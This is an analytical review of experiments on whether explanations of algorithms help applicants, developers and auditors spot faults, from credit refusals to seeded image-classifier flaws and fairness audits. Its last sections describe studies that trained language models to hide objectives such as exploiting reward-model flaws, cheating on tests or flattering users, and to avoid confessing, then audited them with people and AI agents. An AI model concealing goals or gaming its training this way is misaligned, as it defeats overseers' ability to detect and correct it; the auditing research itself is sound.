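To find out whether explanations inform people or pacify them, researchers need to know which decisions are wrong. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, ran such a test for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being five credit applicants in turn, and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision about each one. Participants earned money for correct answers and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes.

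One approval and one refusal were correct, and the other three refusals were wrong. In the first wrong refusal, the algorithm's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In the second, the algorithm refused an applicant solely because of debt collection accounts, even though the applicant earned £180,000. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000.

One randomly chosen group saw all the data available to the algorithm, its sources and the average for past applicants. Another saw only the factors the algorithm had used, with the importance and direction of each factor's effect. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw that combination plus the exact rule behind the decision.

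| Share who challenged the refusal | Data | Factors | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | 6% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| False debt entry | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Relied on debt collection alone | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Ignored the applicant's income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Participants were very good at spotting the false entry, whichever explanation they saw. This supports the advice to show applicants their data. However, participants had the correct facts on the screen, while real applicants may have to remember them or look them up.

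Explaining the algorithm's logic made people less likely to challenge it when it was flawed. Adding the rule alone reduced challenges by 12 percentage points in one case and 5 in the other. Belton and colleagues suggest that people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule was sensible. Their experiment wasn't designed to test this interpretation, but the results fit it.

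People challenged an average of about 2.3 of the four refusals with the data alone and 1.9 with the combination and rule. The whole reduction came from refusals that people should have challenged. Unfounded challenges had little room to fall, since only 6% of people challenged the correct refusal to begin with. A less obviously correct refusal would have been a fairer test of whether explanations can also prevent pointless appeals.

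In the groups that saw the algorithm's logic, 76% to 78% of participants were also confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% in the group that saw only the data. More of them could also name the algorithm's most important factor (83% to 85%, compared with 67%). So an explanation can improve people's understanding of a model in one respect while making them worse at recognising its mistakes.

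The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations in general help people or pacify them. Each type of flawed logic also appeared in just one case, where the applicant's unusually high income made the refusal look odd. If the applicants had earned £30,000, people might have needed more information about the logic to see anything wrong.

Challenging a decision also took one click, which removes most of the human factors that stop people from appealing. Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them.

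A lender could run a more realistic test by randomly sending each refused applicant one of four letters: a bare refusal, a placebo explanation, a counterfactual, or a copy of the data with a form for corrections. Independent reviewers would re-examine every case, including those of people who did not appeal. The researchers could compare how often each letter led to appeals against correct and mistaken refusals, and at which step people gave up. The lender would correct every mistake the reviewers found, so no applicant would lose a loan because they received a less helpful letter.

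## Developers and auditors: finding faults in a model

Developers and auditors have to judge a whole model, whereas a refused applicant has only one decision to examine. An explanation helps developers and auditors if it leads them to faults they would otherwise miss, without making them look for faults that don't exist.

### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can test whether explanations help people find faults in a model by deliberately putting defects, called seeded faults, into it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children at one stage of development, then trained a network to predict each child's stage from the X-ray. The network could learn to identify that stage from the tag instead of the bones.

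The next step is to check that the model has the fault. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to X-rays that the model had put in other groups, and counted how often it switched them to the tagged group. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound only if it switched less than 10% of the time for every fault they were studying.

Researchers then randomly assign people to judge the models with or without explanations, and don't tell them which models are faulty. Each person gives a verdict on each model and a reason. The reason matters because someone who rejects a faulty model for the wrong reason would repair the wrong thing.

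Suppose two groups judge the same 20 faulty and 20 sound models:

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sound models flagged (false alarms) | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Correct verdicts | 24 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

A researcher who tested only faulty models would report that explanations raised the detection rate from 50% to 80%. Including the results for sound models shows that explanations made people more suspicious but no better at telling faulty models from sound ones.

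Psychologists have a standard measure for this, called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = *z*(share of faulty models flagged) − *z*(share of sound models flagged)

Here *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Someone who flags models at random has a d′ of 0, however many they flag. In the example, d′ is 0.59 with explanations and 0.67 without.

More suspicion can still be useful. If each false alarm wastes an afternoon and each missed fault leads to a lawsuit, finding six more faults is worth seven more false alarms. But a manager could probably get a similar result by telling people to be stricter, which is much cheaper than building explanations.

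The tradeoff also looks worse when faults are rare. If the same 20 faulty models were mixed with 380 sound ones, people with explanations would raise 244 flags, of which 16 would be correct. People without explanations would raise 105 flags, of which 10 would be correct. A team that has to investigate 244 flags may soon stop taking them seriously.

### Spotting a fault nobody has mentioned

Adebayo's team asked 200 people to rate how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned some of them about possible false patterns. About half of the 200 had trained a model before, but only 51 called themselves machine-learning researchers or practitioners. The table gives the median ratings.

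| Shown with the predictions | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how sensitive the output is to an idea, such as floppy ears, that the user chooses and illustrates with examples. Only the group that received the warning and saw these scores gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning.

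That conclusion is fair if "effective" means getting people to reject the model. But people without a warning rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one when they saw saliency maps or concept scores, while people who saw only predictions did not. These explanations may therefore have conveyed something, though too little to make people reject the model. The influential training images fit the constructed example better, since people who saw them without a warning gave both models a middling 3. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and the 3 and 4 in the top right of the table, where people preferred the faulty model, suggest a good deal of noise.

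The study's computed results help explain why a warning matters. On the X-rays, four saliency methods pointed to the tag when the model relied on it, and their similarity to an ideal map was between 0.65 and 0.81 (1 means identical). But for models that ignored the tag, similarity to the same map was still between 0.46 and 0.61, so a developer could easily conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. When the planted fault was a blurred background, similarity fell to around 0.2 even for models that relied on it. And when an X-ray has no tag, a map can't point to one. Concept scores have a related limit, because developers must think of a hospital tag before they can test for it.

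*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees, arguing that some explanations may be effective. It proposes a way to score how well any kind of explanation can reveal an unknown false pattern. The two positions are compatible if the explanations contain the information but people fail to extract it. Only a test with people could show that developers can learn to extract it.

An earlier experiment points to the same problem. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. All of them saw maps meant to show which parts of an image the model relied on. When a model had learned to rely on the background, the maps highlighted it, and most participants noticed that this wasn't what they expected. Their median ratings of these models were 2 or 3 out of 5, which suggests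 doubt but not firm rejection. They did reject a model trained on wrong labels, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. Because no group worked without maps, the experiment can't show how much the maps helped.

### Data scientists and popular tools

The best-known study of working professionals is *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). The researchers gave 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company a dataset, a model trained to predict who earned more than $50,000, and one of two widely used tools. Six used a readable model that came with charts of each feature's effect, and five used SHAP with an opaque model. The researchers had built in six problems of the kind that data scientists had described to them in interviews. For example, they changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which produced a strange spike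 on the chart.

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. That average makes the tools look more helpful than they were, because noticing two of the problems didn't depend much on reading a chart. Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were in the data itself, and participants noticed those only 11 times out of a possible 44. Even so, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

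The study had no group without a tool, so it doesn't show that the tools did harm. A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists had a better comparison. Some saw the real charts and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The false charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable. But they did not detectably change how ready people thought the model was for use, or how many people voiced a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Overall, about two-thirds leaned towards deploying the model. Many said they relied on intuition or on the performance figures.

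People found the readable model's charts less demanding than SHAP's and made fewer mistakes reading them. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which people misused or overtrusted tools like these.

### Studies with developers in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies with developers are mostly small, and many ask for opinions. *HiBug2* (2025) presents software that finds groups of images on which a classifier tends to fail. Four practitioners compared it with its predecessor, and all four preferred it on all four criteria. That is encouraging for the designers, but nobody counted the faults the practitioners found or compared using the software with working without any such tool.

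In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), 20 people used explanations inside software for building models without programming. They completed at least 80% of each kind of explanation task. The novices found the explanations useful, accurate and trustworthy, while the experts were more critical, particularly of how complete the explanations were, so a company that asked only novices would get a more favorable assessment.

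Other studies come closer to the work developers and auditors do. In six sessions described in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students looked at the concepts an image classifier used and marked the ones it shouldn't rely on. This tests a step that leads directly to a repair. But the students knew they were looking for false patterns, which was the easier condition in Adebayo's experiment.

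*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) uses an even more practical measure, asking 21 developers to choose a repair for each of four debugging problems. The problems were reproduced from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The developers had a diagnosis from the researchers' software for two of the problems and only the usual logs and outputs for the other two. The study collected only 42 answers with a diagnosis and 42 without, and it can't reveal false alarms because every problem had a real fault.

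*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the largest recent study, tested analysts rather than developers. It compared eight versions of the calculation behind SHAP across 3,735 interactions between people and AI. The explanations did not improve the analysts' performance but consistently raised their confidence. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that large on developers looking for faults.

### Why people find explanations helpful but can't check them

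Developers' own reports are much more positive. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project, 52.9% of whom had wanted to debug or improve a model. Of the 34, 76.5% said the explanations had helped significantly or moderately. However, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Another 44.1% checked whether the explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, and 11.8% (four people) ran a user study. When choosing a method, 52.9% considered how easy it was to implement or how good its documentation was, 47.1% its popularity, and 29.4% whether rigorous research supported it.

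Fifteen of the 34 people said they didn't know how to check quality and 26 said the explanations were helpful, so at least seven must have said both.

Explanations with many false alarms could still be useful to a developer who treats them as leads to check. If a saliency map seems to point to a hospital tag in an image, the developer can cover the tag and run the model again. If the prediction changes, the map was helpful, whether or not it was faithful in general. If the lead is wrong, the developer loses about an hour.

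People may also call an explanation helpful for reasons other than finding faults. Enhancing trust was a goal for 58.8% of the respondents, and an explanation can do that without teaching anyone anything true about the model. Five respondents had not checked whether their explanations were correct, but assumed they were because they matched expectations. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), which surveyed software developers, raises a similar worry that explanations may mainly support suspicions that experienced developers already have. Developers would always find such explanations helpful, but would not learn from them about faults that nobody suspects.

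Memory probably adds to the effect, because developers remember when a chart exposed a broken column in the data but cannot remember faults that the charts didn't reveal and nobody found. The gap between the analysts' confidence and performance also shows that people can feel better informed without doing better.

Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that Kaur's study had shown practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misread. In addition, 70.6% of respondents were academics and only 17.6%, or six people, worked in industry. The survey is reasonable evidence that explanations are useful to researchers as a source of ideas, but it provides very little evidence about how many faults a company's developers find with them.

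The other common complaint, also from 44.1% of respondents, was trouble explaining the results to end users. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) suggests why. In two experiments, 194 people on a graduate course designed explanations for a device that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. Most could use the software libraries competently, but they often failed to consider how people would use the explanations in practice.

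### How an auditor's position differs

A developer can usually open the training data, retrain the model and ask a colleague why the data includes a particular column, but an auditor may be able to do none of these. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes auditors who test the system themselves, with full or mediated access, from those who review the company's own testing. An auditor's level of access affects which explanations they can produce. LIME only requires submitting inputs and seeing outputs, but many saliency maps require access to the network's internal calculations. An auditor who only reviews the company's documents sees only the explanations the company chose to include.

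Testing the system directly makes it harder for an auditor to rubber-stamp the company's work. But according to the same framework, auditors who run the tests may not be independent enough to judge how rigorous those tests were.

False alarms do more harm to auditors than to developers. A developer can follow ten false leads over a month and lose little, while an auditor with two weeks on site can follow perhaps three. An auditor who publicly reports a fault that isn't there also loses credibility. An explanation that suits developers as a source of leads may therefore not suit auditors.

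The main difference between debugging and auditing is that developers generally want to find faults in their own model before a customer does, whereas a company under audit wants to pass. Researchers have shown that builders can manipulate feature attributions to mislead people, as Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2020. An auditor should therefore prefer independently computed explanations to ones the company supplies.

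*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) collects 390 tools for AI audits and reports interviews with 35 people from 24 organisations who build such tools or carry out audits. The interviews covered the tools people used and the obstacles they met. The interviews are useful for designing a realistic test, but they don't show whether auditors find more faults with explanations than without them.

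### Explanations in fairness audits

The closest evidence comes from experiments on whether people notice that a model discriminates. An early one, *Explaining Models* (Dodge et al., 2019), tested four styles of explanation on more than 160 crowd workers. Some styles were better at exposing unfairness in the model as a whole, and others at exposing unequal treatment of particular people.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a harder case, in which the model discriminates through a stand-in for gender. They trained a model to predict whether people would repay small loans and deliberately biased it against women. One version used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Participants judged ten applications with the AI's prediction, and some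 also saw how much each feature had contributed to it.

The explanations helped people notice the bias when gender was listed, but not when the list included university, a stand-in for gender. Auditors need help spotting stand-ins because companies often remove gender or race from a model's inputs but leave the stand-ins. In both cases, people who saw explanations went along with the biased predictions more, so their own decisions became less fair.

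After the first ten applications, the researchers told participants that the model treated men and women unequally, and told some of them which universities were linked to women. Participants who had both facts were better at recognising the hidden bias, and they predicted repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. An auditor could discover the unequal treatment without explanations, by comparing the model's predictions for men and women. Among the ten applications, the model predicted that two of five women and three of five men would repay. The women's rate was 67% of the men's, well under the study's 80% threshold for equal treatment. With thousands of predictions and the applicants' genders, this comparison would be a far better test of bias than reading individual explanations. Explanations become useful afterwards, for finding out which feature is responsible.

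*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) examines what happens when a model's builder discloses a lot of accurate but irrelevant information. The study's model predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam, which qualifies people to practise law, and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

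Each of the 83 crowd workers saw eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's details, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule.

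Some of these results are weaker than the title suggests. The groups differed significantly in how fair they thought the model was on race, but not on gender, bias in general or ethics. The researchers also left out anything that would have exposed the rule, such as feature importance, and showed how similar candidates had done in the exam instead of what the model had predicted for them. The experiment therefore shows that a company could make a discriminatory model look better using only true statements, not that honest explanations hide discrimination.

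*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from testing five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP, on people without expertise in machine learning. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, largely because they had noticed the bias, which is the effect an explanation should have in an audit.

Neither Goyal's experiment nor Correll's included a fair model, so their results can't separate participants who detected bias from those who would suspect any model. More importantly, the participants were not auditors. A professional would probably ask for the predictions broken down by race and gender rather than try to infer discrimination from eight cases. There is little evidence on human auditors. None of the studies described here gave professional auditors a mix of sound and faulty models, with and without explanations,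 and counted the faults they found.

### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

In the experiment closest to a realistic audit, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers during training. Four teams with different levels of access to the model then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

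This shows that skilled people can sometimes uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often. Three succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

It shows even less about interpretability tools, which look at the computations inside a model. Teams differ in skill and luck as well as in access. Even if access made no difference, and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. When a team succeeds with several tools, its success doesn't show which ones it needed. The teams also examined only one model, which had a real fault, so the result doesn't show whether they would raise a false alarm about a sound one.

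Experiments like this are hard to repeat because auditors are scarce and a team that knows the answer can't search the same model again. In another such experiment, which Sheshadri and colleagues also cite, auditors who could only submit inputs and read outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### AI agents as auditors

Researchers have started to use AI agents as auditors to get around the shortage of people. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 faulty models for such agents to audit. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

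An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each of the 56 models and then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set, compared with four teams of people.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
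|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without looking inside the model. Tools that do look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and with the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat.

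Some of the failures resemble those of Kaur's data scientists, who didn't use the evidence on their screens. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that can be labelled, found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agents then asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The honesty tool instead led models to make false confessions of misconduct, which the agents wasted effort pursuing. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" to mean that a tool that does well when tested by itself may not help the agent that uses it.

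This is a good argument against relying on functional evaluation alone for explanations in general, but it is weaker evidence about which tools human auditors should use. A person might recognise the significance of a feature that the agent overlooked, but would find it much harder than the agent would to read hundreds of sampled outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect a tool's packaging to matter less as agents improve, so the tools might rank differently with a stronger agent. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than accidental faults, because this kind of narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model.

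The scoring has the same gap as most of the studies with people. All 56 models were faulty, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the success rates correspond only to the top row of the constructed example. An agent that accused every model of the same ten faults, including flattery and secret loyalties, would do quite well. Adding sound models and a penalty for wrong accusations would fix this with little effort. Researchers could then give a few human teams a random selection of the same models and tools, to see whether the tools that help the agents also help people.
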